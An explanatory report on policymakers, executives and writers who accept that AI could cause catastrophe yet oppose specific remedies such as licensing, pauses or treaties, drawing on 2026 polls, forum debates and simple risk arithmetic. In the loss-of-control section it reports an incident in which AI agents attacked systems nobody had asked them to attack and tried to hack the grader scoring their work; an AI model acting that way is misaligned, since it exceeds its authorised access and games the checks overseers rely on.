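# Accepting the Danger of AI While Opposing the Proposed Remedy

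## What it means to fear AI and oppose its regulation

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the whole AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. A few days later the American vice president, JD Vance, responded on the *All-In* podcast. Vance said everybody he knew had told him that Amodei was "very earnest", and added that "he genuinely cares about this". But Vance rejected the proposed remedy, which he took to be "a one-world governance structure for artificial intelligence", according to Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026).

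Since 2023 a number of officials, executives and writers have said that AI could do catastrophic harm while opposing the laws, treaties or slowdowns that other people propose to prevent it. The risk premise is the claim that a technology could cause very serious harm, up to human extinction. A remedy is a specific law, treaty, agency or slowdown proposed to reduce that harm. A person holds this position if they accept the risk premise and want the danger reduced, but reject the proposed remedy because they think it is a poor way to do so.

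By that standard, Vance is a less clear example than he seems. "Earnest" describes Amodei, and someone can think him sincere but wrong. Vance did tell reporters that AI obviously brings risks as well as benefits, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *万斯谈美国AI新动向* (2026), but this doesn't show that he fears AI, since people say the same about cars.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, is a clearer example of this position. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he took seriously the possibility that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will arrive soon, but said that most current proposals for governing it are premature. He wants layers of technical defence and private governance instead, because he thinks society should prefer measures it is unlikely to regret.

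### Three positions that resemble it

The position most easily confused with this one is denial that AI is dangerous. According to 凤凰网, President Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, that "negative forces" were hyping the dangers of AI and that these dangers would not materialize. Someone who believes this can oppose a law without arguing about how it would work, because no burden is worth accepting to prevent a harm that isn't coming.

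Someone else may accept the danger but rank it below another concern. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that the president has resisted a slowdown because China would gain an advantage. That reason applies whether or not AI is dangerous, so one politician can give both answers within a few weeks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby describes a wider conflict among American policymakers' goals of staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive. A policymaker who gives up some safety for the sake of the other goals objects to what the remedy would sacrifice, and would still object if it were proven to work.

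People use "If we slow down, China wins" to make two different claims. One is that national power matters more than safety. The other is that a Chinese lead would itself make a catastrophe more likely, for example because Chinese developers would take fewer precautions. Only the second is an objection to the remedy as a means of reducing danger, so a speaker's position is unclear until they say which claim they mean.

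Some people want regulation but oppose one version of it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, calls a race among unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. He still attacks Amodei's plan, because he doubts that the AI industry should police itself and does not want the head of the leading company setting the pace. He might accept a better plan run by someone else. A legislator who votes against a bill because of its drafting, but would vote for an amended one, also belongs in this group.

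Most of these cases differ in how the objector would respond if someone showed that the remedy would reduce the danger. Someone who denies the danger would not change their mind, because they think there is nothing to reduce. Someone with other priorities would still say no, or would at least want to negotiate. Karpf already wants a binding rule and would ask who wrote it. Someone who holds the position this report describes should change their mind, or explain which other measure would reduce the danger more.

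The same person can support one remedy for AI's dangers and oppose another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation on the most capable AI models, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". So Amodei, whom Vance treats as the advocate of regulation, also accepts the danger while opposing a proposed remedy. A useful question about whether he supports regulation has to specify the harm and the remedy.

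### The harms

People who talk about catastrophic risk from AI usually mean one of three things, and they do not all fear the same one.

Misuse is the simplest danger. A person who wants to do harm gets help from an AI model that they could not have got elsewhere, for instance in making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The model can do this without malfunctioning, simply by doing what the user asks, and it makes skills that used to be rare available to anyone with an account. Amodei argues that the size of this risk depends on developers' safeguards and how well they test them.

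Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Amodei rests much of his case on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a swarm like this could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A reader can accept that the incident happened without accepting the timetable in his forecast.

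The third harm is concentration of power. A company or state that controls the most capable AI might gain an advantage that courts, voters and competitors could no longer check. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker attributed to Anthropic a "maximalist" vision in which the company and the American government alone would decide who had access to the most advanced systems. Fortune (2026) reported the remark and Amodei's long public defence of the company in reply. Baker's account was secondhand, but the fear behind it is relevant here because some remedies could also concentrate power. A person can fear an agency with the power to decide who may build AI for the same reason they fear the technology.

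In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of American adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

### The remedies

The proposals range from requiring companies to disclose information to stopping them altogether. Disclosure rules, the lightest, require a developer to publish or report information such as its safety plans, test results or accidents, but leave every decision about what to build to the company.

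Outside audits add a check on whether the disclosures are true. Amodei's version is the "embedded evaluator", a team from another organisation that works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic has adopted this. This is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges the company to keep. Someone can welcome the promise and still oppose a law that would require the same of every firm.

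Pre-release approval, or licensing, goes much further because it bars a company from releasing a model until a public authority permits it. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. Fortune countered that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

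Under liability rules, developers don't need permission, but they have to pay for the harm their models cause, and that prospect should make them careful beforehand. This suits harms of moderate size. It works badly when the damage exceeds what the company could pay, and it does nothing about a catastrophe after which no lawsuit would be possible.

A pause would halt the development of more capable models for some period. Amodei distinguishes this from "pacing", in which training would continue while companies took enough time to make each model safe. He also thinks the pause some people called for in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. A treaty would bind states, which raises the problem of verifying that each one complies. Partly for this reason, Amodei's plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments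 only "to the extent this is possible".

An objection to one of these remedies rarely applies to the others. If officials lack the expertise to judge a model, that is a reason to oppose pre-release approval, but it has little bearing on a rule that companies must report accidents. If a rival state would cheat, a treaty may not work, but a California court can still award damages. Vance's complaint about one-world governance applies at most to the last of Amodei's three steps, and not to the embedded evaluators. It is a strong description even of that last step, which asks governments to coordinate and does not propose a world authority.

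### How many people hold both beliefs

Surveys show that many people worry about AI and many doubt the government, but they reveal much less about how many people both fear AI and oppose a remedy.

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults about both the effects of AI and its regulation (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Forty per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Sixty-seven per cent had "not too much" or "no" confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

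The party breakdown of that last figure suggests that many respondents were judging whoever was in office rather than opposing regulation. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government on AI. By 2026, under a Republican president, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. A Pew survey of March 2025, cited by The Next Web, had already found the reversal, with 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats having at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI.

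Democrats are also the most supportive of regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade. The survey also asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, according to the center's *AI Topline*. Overall, 65% chose too little and 8% too much. Democrats have less confidence in the regulator than Republicans do, yet 77% of them chose too little, compared with 53% of Republicans.

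Later polls had similar results. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Asked to name up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, the most common answer, and 33% chose a new federal agency. In Quinnipiac University's September poll of adults nationwide, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed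 this.

All of these surveys report the two answers separately. Knowing that 40% of people gave one answer and 67% another does not reveal how many gave both. It does set limits. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller figure, and it cannot fall below the sum of the two minus 100 (or zero, if that is negative). For Pew's 40% and 67%, between 7% and 40% of adults must hold both views. The same arithmetic, which ignores sampling error, gives these ranges:

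| Survey (2026) | Worry about AI | Second answer | Share who gave both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Bad for society: 40% | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI: 67% | 7–40% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Advancing too quickly: 63% | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI: 67% | 30–63% |
| Labow | Developing too quickly: 64% | Trust neither party on AI: 39% | 3–39% |
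| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Bad for the country: 42% | Government has done too much to regulate AI: 8% | 0–8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned for human survival: 73% | Oppose independent safety standards: 9% | 0–9% |

Worry combined with distrust may therefore be very common. Worry combined with opposition to regulation in general, or to something as mild as safety standards, is rare. In the two surveys that allow an estimate, fewer than one adult in ten held both views. These figures are for the general public and are weak evidence of what the officials and executives who write or fight the laws think.

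Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, and 30% chose a stronger remedy, which was to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The other 70% chose another option or gave no answer. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 43% of adults had that concern but did not choose to stop development. They did not necessarily oppose a stop, however, and most of the 70% wanted AI companies to slow down.

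## When the two beliefs are consistent

People who tell a pollster that AI could threaten human survival, but do not choose to stop its development, are not contradicting themselves. Whether to adopt a given law or treaty depends on the danger of the technology, but also on the law itself, the officials who would run it and what would happen without it. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, makes the point about government in general, writing that believing AI could end humanity "does not imply that governments should have greater influence over its development". Some of the best replies are in the comments on the post, which appeared on LessWrong.

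An advocate who starts from the danger needs four more premises to arrive at a remedy:

- The remedy would reduce the danger if people carried it out as designed.
- They would in fact carry it out that way, or nearly.
- It would not create another danger of comparable size.
- It would do better than the baseline, meaning what would happen if nobody adopted it, and better than the other remedies available.

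Someone can reject any one of these and still be as frightened of AI as the advocate is.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in the comments that the people Tabarrok was addressing already know how often regulation goes wrong. He said their argument is that a world that does not regulate AI is "even more doomed", and he compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. The comparison shows that a risky remedy can be worth trying. But surgeons usually know how often an operation succeeds, and nobody has such a record for laws on frontier AI, so advocates still have to argue for the particular law they propose.

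### "It will not work"

Companies may comply with a rule only on paper. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another forum post, predicts that companies will pass off a more dangerous model as a slightly improved old one to avoid the cost of certifying it again. It compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX 8, an airliner that had two crashes after Boeing presented it to regulators as a version of an older aircraft.

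Legislators can make relabelling less useful to a company by basing rules on what a model can do, whatever its maker calls it. Kokotajlo's minimal proposal takes this approach, as it would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems are capable of. Somebody would still have to check what the companies report, and the company will usually know more than the checker.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which supports strict limits, points out that AI improves through both greater computing power and better algorithms. If a treaty limited only chips, algorithms would keep improving until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous and monitoring data centres was no longer enough. Restricting research too might solve this, but it would make the treaty far more intrusive. Someone who called the narrow treaty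 useless may well call the broader one oppressive, and both objections could be correct.

### "It will backfire"

A backfire objection is the claim that a remedy would increase the danger its supporters want to reduce. The blogger 1a3orn illustrated it with four short stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*.

In one story, Alice, who works on a company's safety team, suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities she hasn't finished exploring. A federal agency won't approve the model until she fixes its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos and heavy piercings, so her manager orders her to work only on that. In another, officials refuse a small group computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, while they approve huge runs for defence contractors. In a third, the United States bans advanced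 AI and the researchers move abroad. One to four years later the world is back where it started, except that the work now happens in countries that care less about safety. In the last, a licensing law wipes out open models, which anyone can download and study, and leaves three corporations producing more than half of everything manufactured in America.

1a3orn doesn't expect all of this to happen, and some of the stories exclude each other. But 1a3orn predicts that more than one of these mechanisms will operate if heavy regulation passes.

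Slowing AI could also slow the research that would make it safe. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, may depend on having more capable systems to experiment on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents this as one of the arguments for racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), then argues against racing.

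How well this argument holds depends on the remedy. 1a3orn's stories are mostly about approvals, licences and bans, but a law that made Alice's employer publish her unresolved worries would have helped her. Without the agency, her manager might have given her two more months to investigate, or he might have released the model that week. Kokotajlo told his critics that he wouldn't campaign for more AI regulation in general, only for targeted rules, and that he was very concerned about whether governments would implement them well.

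The alignment argument is also incomplete, because researchers can keep studying existing models during a slowdown. The objector has to add that there is little left to learn from those models, which was more plausible for the models of 2023 than it is for current ones.

### "It creates a worse danger"

A remedy might reduce the danger from AI but make the world more dangerous overall. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote in the LessWrong discussion that the kind of regulation the most pessimistic people think would be sufficient has a significant chance of leading to catastrophe through totalitarianism. The investor Peter Thiel shares this fear.

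Wei Dai, a computer scientist who says he has arguably lived under totalitarianism, drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks AGI itself raises the risk of tyranny, and he supports a pause partly to gain time to deal with that risk. Tabarrok unintentionally gives him some support by predicting that governments will want AI for predictive policing and propaganda, whatever rules they write for private firms. The objector therefore cannot assume that rejecting the remedy would leave no risk of tyranny. The objection to a particular law depends on how much the law would add to that risk, and a duty to report accidents adds very little.

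Delaying AI would also lead to deaths if AI would speed up medicine. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, used the pre-pandemic death rate of about 0.7% a year as a rough estimate of the share of people who would die because of a one-year pause. This is close to an upper limit, because it includes everyone who dies that year, as if earlier AI would have saved them all. Kokotajlo accepted this figure as the minimum benefit that would justify a pause to people who care mainly about those now alive. He guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the chances of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett replied that he put the chance of catastrophe at not much above 10%, so a pause would have to remove nearly all of the risk to help that much.

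### "The wrong people will run it"

Tabarrok's main complaint is that politicians have little incentive to prevent a global catastrophe. He expects them to neglect it because most of the harm would fall outside their own country and after the next election. They do have reasons to build military AI and to protect organised groups such as copyright holders. His evidence includes a Senate hearing at which a senator quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superhuman machine intelligence a threat to the existence of humanity, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

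Tabarrok also treats the success of the 1970s environmental movement as the most that safety campaigners could hope for. The movement won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes American agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Yet he says the law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so it has become an obstacle to cutting emissions. 1a3orn uses the same example.

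A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone who distrusts governments for their short-term thinking would trust firms, which care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that markets give owners a reason to look further ahead. For example, a farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. This argument works for farms but fails for catastrophes, much as liability does, because after an extinction there would be no buyer to offer a lower price. Tabarrok grants that the incentives of firms are "very misaligned in important ways".

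The environmental example is stronger evidence, but it concerns permits, so it counts against pre-release approval much more than against liability, which requires no permit. The risk of regulatory capture, where rules end up serving the firms they should restrain, also differs between remedies. Kokotajlo considers capture a serious risk, and thinks a plain pause would be harder to capture than a more nuanced scheme because it leaves less to negotiate. The rule that best avoids capture may therefore have far greater drawbacks of other kinds.

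### "Rivals will not comply"

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. The objection is serious if it is read as a claim about safety rather than national power, and advocates of a treaty accept much of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for global enforcement because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, find the same problem within the industry, where almost as much risk would remain if a single major developer did not slow down with the others.

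They also report that Beijing rejected the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and that the science of verification, or how each side checks that the others are complying, is still "nascent".

Even so, a lead allows some delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses alone while a rival six months behind keeps working, and finds that the leader can stop for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it. Catching up takes that long because about 81% of the rival's early progress comes from advances that spread from the leader, and these run out when the leader stops. But the 12 months come largely from an assumption about how quickly the rival catches up, so the figure illustrates how much delay such a lead would allow and is not a measurement of China. In the model, the objection is decisive against a three-year pause by one country but weak against a three-month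 pause.

For anything longer, supporters mostly propose making the restraint mutual. Hal Brands, a foreign policy scholar, argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that a country considering a pause must seriously pursue Chinese restraint in return. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein think China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual deal.

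The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin rejects the premise that China won't slow down if America does, calling it "complete BS" on the CFR podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Beijing's reaction in September counts against him, although Singer thinks it probably reflected the politics of the moment and may change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Nobody has tested whether China would follow an American slowdown, and neither country may be willing to go first. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, warns that key groups may not engage with pacing at all until the American or the Chinese government treats it as at least a possibility. When each side cites the other's refusal as the reason for its own, the refusals are poor evidence of what either would do if both were asked together.

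### "It is too early to know what to require"

This is Dean Ball's objection to most current proposals. One reason for it is that experts don't agree on what makes a model safe. 1a3orn remarks that there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as there are theorists, and the rules that trap Alice were written before the discovery that worries her. If a legislature writes today's best guess into law, engineers may have to follow it long after they know a better method.

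In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that if evidence is lacking, regulation should first aim to produce it. They list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study the risks, and find that seven governments or blocs, including the United States, China and the EU, could do much more to pursue these goals. They add that demanding very strong evidence tends to leave some risks out of consideration altogether, and that defenders of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s made this demand to delay regulation.

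The history is a reason to be suspicious of the demand, but it does not show that the demand is unreasonable this time. The rest of the reply is stronger. Not knowing what standard to set is a reason to oppose licensing, which needs a standard, but not a reason to oppose a duty to report test results, which would help people find one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also widens what should count as evidence to include simulations and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. These methods can reveal a danger before it harms anyone. For a catastrophe such as extinction, only evidence gathered beforehand is useful, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

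### Hirschman's three theses

Much of this reasoning is older than AI. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two hundred years of arguments against reform, from the French Revolution to the welfare state, and found three that recurred. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022) restates them. The futility thesis is that a reform will not noticeably reduce the problem, the perversity thesis is that it will make the problem worse, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger something else of value, such as liberty or economic growth.

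The objection that a remedy will not work is a futility argument, the objection that it will backfire is a perversity argument, and the fear that it will lead to tyranny is a jeopardy argument. The claim that rivals won't comply is a futility argument if the speaker thinks the danger would stay the same, and a perversity argument if the speaker thinks it would grow. Distrust of the people in charge is better described as a reason to expect one of these three outcomes. Someone who says "too early" may mean only that they would like to decide later.

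Recognising the type of an argument does not refute it. Hirschman thought perverse effects were much rarer than people claimed, but he did not deny that they exist. Sunstein gives an example from pensions, where critics of automatic enrolment argued that it had often reduced total saving. More people joined the schemes, but many who would have chosen a higher contribution stayed at the default of 3%. Perversity claims need to be checked, and Sunstein complains that people who make them often don't try to do so.

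Hirschman returned to the subject in The American Prospect, this time with advice for reformers. He recalled a plan to take child support directly from absent fathers' wages. Somebody circulated a memorandum listing what might go wrong: fathers might press for abortions, take unrecorded jobs, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman thought it sensible to consider such reactions in advance, but observed that we learn "very little about their likely incidence" by imagining them. Likewise, 1a3orn's stories show how regulation could backfire, but not how often it would.

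Hirschman also warned that reformers often avoid discussing perverse effects by saying that disaster is so near that people must act whatever the consequences. Kokotajlo's "even more doomed" comes close to that argument, but the resemblance doesn't show whether he is right. Hirschman was thinking mainly of people who used the threat of revolution to sell social programmes, and sometimes a disaster really is near.

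### An illustrative calculation

Fear of AI affects some objections differently from others. Simple arithmetic, with numbers invented for illustration, makes the difference clear.

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe without the remedy, *q* the chance that people carry the remedy out properly, and *r* the share of the risk that the remedy removes if they do. The remedy lowers the chance of catastrophe by *p* × *q* × *r*. If *p* is 10%, *q* is 50% and *r* is 30%, the reduction is 1.5 percentage points. If *p* is 50% instead, the reduction is 7.5 points.

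Suppose the remedy also creates a separate danger, such as a small chance of tyranny, that is as bad as adding 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. This added danger is the same however dangerous AI is. Someone who puts *p* at 10% should reject the remedy, and someone who puts it at 50% should accept it. The break-even point is 20%, where the benefit is also 3 points. The two people could agree on everything about the law and disagree only about how dangerous AI is. Similarly, by Barnett's figure, a one-year pause has to lower the risk by 0.7 points to be worthwhile. That is 7% of the risk if *p* is 10%, but only 1.4% if *p* is 50%.

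Now drop the separate danger and let the remedy backfire. With chance *b* it goes wrong and raises the risk by a share *k*. The net reduction becomes

*p*(*qr* − *bk*).

Whether this is positive or negative depends only on the part in brackets, which does not include *p*. If *b* is 30% and *k* is 50%, then *qr* and *bk* are both 15%, and the remedy achieves nothing on average.

| Chance of catastrophe without the remedy (*p*) | Reduction if the remedy cannot backfire | The same, less a separate danger worth 3 points | Reduction if it can backfire |
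|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points | −1.5 points | 0 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 1.5 points | 0 |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 4.5 points | 0 |

So greater fear of AI weakens an objection about costs, but not an objection that the remedy would backfire. It can even make the backfire worse. If *k* were 60%, the remedy would add 0.3 percentage points of risk when *p* is 10%, and 1.5 when *p* is 50%. "But you admit that AI might kill everyone" is a fair answer to someone who complains about compliance costs, but it doesn't answer 1a3orn's objection that the remedy would backfire.

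The formula fails when *p* is very high, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If someone thinks catastrophe is 80% likely, a backfire can add at most 20 points, which raises the risk by a quarter. With the other numbers unchanged, the remedy would then lower the risk by 6 points on balance. This may be why the most pessimistic people are so unimpressed by backfire objections. Seth Herd, one of the LessWrong commenters, said that many people there thought the situation so desperate that gambling on any change would make sense, though he did not think so himself. Ngo answered this attitude with a remark by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that if your worldview implies that everything is doomed, your best hope is that it is wrong, and in that case you would not want mistaken people taking big risks.

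Ngo also said that people who put the chance of doom at 10% and those who put it above 80% might no longer be natural allies on regulation. He gave two reasons, and only the first should depend on how likely someone thinks doom is. The first was totalitarianism, a separate danger that the 80% group would naturally accept more of. The second was that governments might be worse than companies at aligning AI. This is a backfire objection, so someone at 10% and someone at 50% should be able to agree about it.

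### Waiting and reversing

"Not yet" is the hardest objection to assess, because waiting can be wise or disastrous depending on what happens in the meantime. Waiting is useful when people will learn something that could change their decision and will still be able to act on it.

The same invented numbers can be used to show how much. Suppose *q*, *r* and *b* stay the same, but a backfire raises the risk by only 20%. Adopting the remedy now would then remove 9% of the risk on average. Suppose also that a year of study would reveal whether the remedy would work, backfire or do nothing. People could then adopt it only if it would work, which would remove 15% of the risk on average, provided they still had the chance. Waiting is better as long as the probability of losing that chance is below 40%. This assumes that the study gives a perfect answer. People would learn less from a real study, so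 the tolerable probability would be lower, and if they would learn nothing, there would be no reason to wait.

People can lose the chance to act in several ways. The catastrophe may happen before they act. A company that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Industries also become harder to regulate as they grow, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes from past cases, including tobacco, that early opportunities to make policy matter a good deal.

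Timing affects whether a pause would help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that stops at one level of capability while the supply of computing power keeps growing. The model it already has remains a danger during the pause. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly chances of catastrophe added together) but reduces later hazard by 0.201, because the early model is not very dangerous. A pause that begins at month 12.8 adds as much hazard as it prevents, and any later pause makes things worse. Someone could therefore support a pause this year and oppose the same pause eighteen months later without any change of principle. The result depends on the assumption that the hazard of each advance rises in proportion to its speed. If it rises faster than that, a developer racing to catch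 up after a pause could undo some of the gain.

A mistaken rule also does less harm if a legislature can easily repeal it, but governments often don't repeal such rules. One of 1a3orn's characters sighs that governments aren't exactly "corrigible", the word AI researchers use for a system that lets people correct it. An expiry date would help by forcing legislators to vote again once they know more, which makes a reporting rule safer to try. But it could make a pause more dangerous, because chips may pile up unused during the pause and developers could use them all at once when it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this could produce a very fast takeoff.

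Delay means choosing the baseline, which has its own risks. In his post, Tabarrok gives many reasons to distrust governments and grants that private incentives are "far from perfect", but he does not estimate how things would go if companies carried on alone. Kokotajlo asked him directly what he thought would happen without regulation. Anyone who accepts the risk premise should answer that question, because they have already agreed that doing nothing could end in catastrophe. Ball answers it by proposing technical defences and private governance, a plan that others can compare with a licence or a pause.

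The comparison can also lead an objector to support a different law. Suppose the licensing law in the table achieves nothing on average because it may backfire, while a disclosure rule has an 80% chance of proper implementation, would then remove 10% of the risk, and could hardly backfire. The disclosure rule would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.8 points if *p* is 10% and by 4 points if *p* is 50%. An objector who accepts those numbers has reason to reject the licensing law and to support the disclosure rule, unless the rule does more harm than good overall.

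## How interests shape the position and how sincerity can be tested

Nobody has measured the numbers in calculations like these, so people who argue about a licensing law have to guess how often officials would carry it out properly and how badly it could backfire. Their interests can influence these guesses without their noticing. An executive whose company would pay for the law might put the chance of a backfire at 40%, when someone with the same information but no stake in the law would say 20%.

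### How an interest influences a sincere person

Psychologists call the main process motivated reasoning. *Their Economy and Our Health*, a study of how to communicate climate change, describes two forms of it. In confirmation bias, people look for information that supports what they already believe. In disconfirmation bias, they find fault with information that threatens it. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found that Democrats and Republicans alike disparaged the other party's arguments on issues such as affirmative action while seeking evidence for their own party's claims.

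Suppose an executive receives two reports on licensing, one favourable and one hostile. She asks how large the favourable report's sample was, who paid for it and whether its results would hold for AI. She forwards the hostile one to her colleagues without asking the same questions. Her bias lies in questioning only one report, and someone who read only her criticisms would not notice it, because all three questions are fair.

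People's positions also depend on whom they regularly hear from. An AI executive hears every week from engineers, lawyers and investors who can explain in detail how a proposed rule would burden their company, but seldom from the people an accident would harm. A legislator who gets most of their technical explanations from lobbyists is in a similar situation. After a few years, the industry's view can feel like common sense to them, even if nobody has offered or accepted a favour.

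Selection can have this effect even if nobody changes their mind. A company racing to build more capable AI is unlikely to appoint a chief executive who thinks the race should stop, and a researcher who comes to think so may resign. Presidents choose their advisers in a similar way. People in these jobs may have held their views for years before they had anything to gain from them, so it would be unfair to say that money changed their minds. But their agreement with one another is weak evidence that they are right, because most people who disagreed didn't get the job or didn't keep it.

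None of this is lying. A liar says something they believe to be false, so their private messages may reveal a different opinion. A biased person's private messages would contain the same opinion as their speeches.

### What executives and officials could gain or lose

An executive's most immediate worry is usually competition. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so an executive may resist a rule that binds only companies in one state but welcome the same rule if it binds everyone. Investors add to the pressure because they bought their shares expecting growth. Liability can lead executives to oppose a rule or support it. Required model testing produces documents that an injured person's lawyers can use, but proof of compliance may also help the company in court.

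Some rules burden a company's rivals more than the company itself. A licence that costs $20 million to get, for example, would take 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but all the annual revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million. The large company's executive might think the licence is a sensible precaution while the start-up's founder thinks it is a disaster, and both might be sincere.

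Officials have to win elections, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that most voters in both parties want more regulation of AI. But people can want regulation and still vote on the price of food. Officials then have more freedom to please donors, who now include AI companies, or other groups in their party's coalition. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025) examines how partisanship develops on a subject like AI, where early policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and on legislative debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Once a party has taken a side, a legislator who breaks with it may face political consequences, whatever they think of the bill.

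Officials who deal with foreign affairs also expect blame if a rival state gets ahead, which could happen before the next election. Some officials own shares that a new rule would make less valuable, and some come from the industry or hope to work in it. David Sacks, for instance, came to the White House from venture capital. But officials can also gain from regulation, because an agency that licenses AI models needs staff and a budget, and its director becomes important.

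### Solution aversion

Psychologists have tested whether dislike of a remedy can change what people believe about the danger. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) named this tendency and proposed that Republicans doubted climate science partly because they disliked the solutions that usually came with it, such as taxes and regulation.

Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports four studies, three of them experiments with samples of 120 to 188 people. In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the twenty-first century. Some then evaluated a policy response that emphasised a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, and others evaluated one that emphasised the free market, for example through innovative green technology. The researchers also asked participants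 how much warming they expected.

When the proposed policy was regulation, 22% of Republicans thought temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% when the policy was the free market. The scientific claim was the same in both cases. Democrats' beliefs did not vary with the policy.

Another experiment, on air pollution that damages the lungs, also concerned the environment, so the results so far could have meant that only conservatives reason this way. To test the other political side, Campbell and Kay had participants read about violent home break-ins together with a proposal for either looser or tighter gun laws. When the proposal was for looser laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen. Campbell said of the general pattern that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem".

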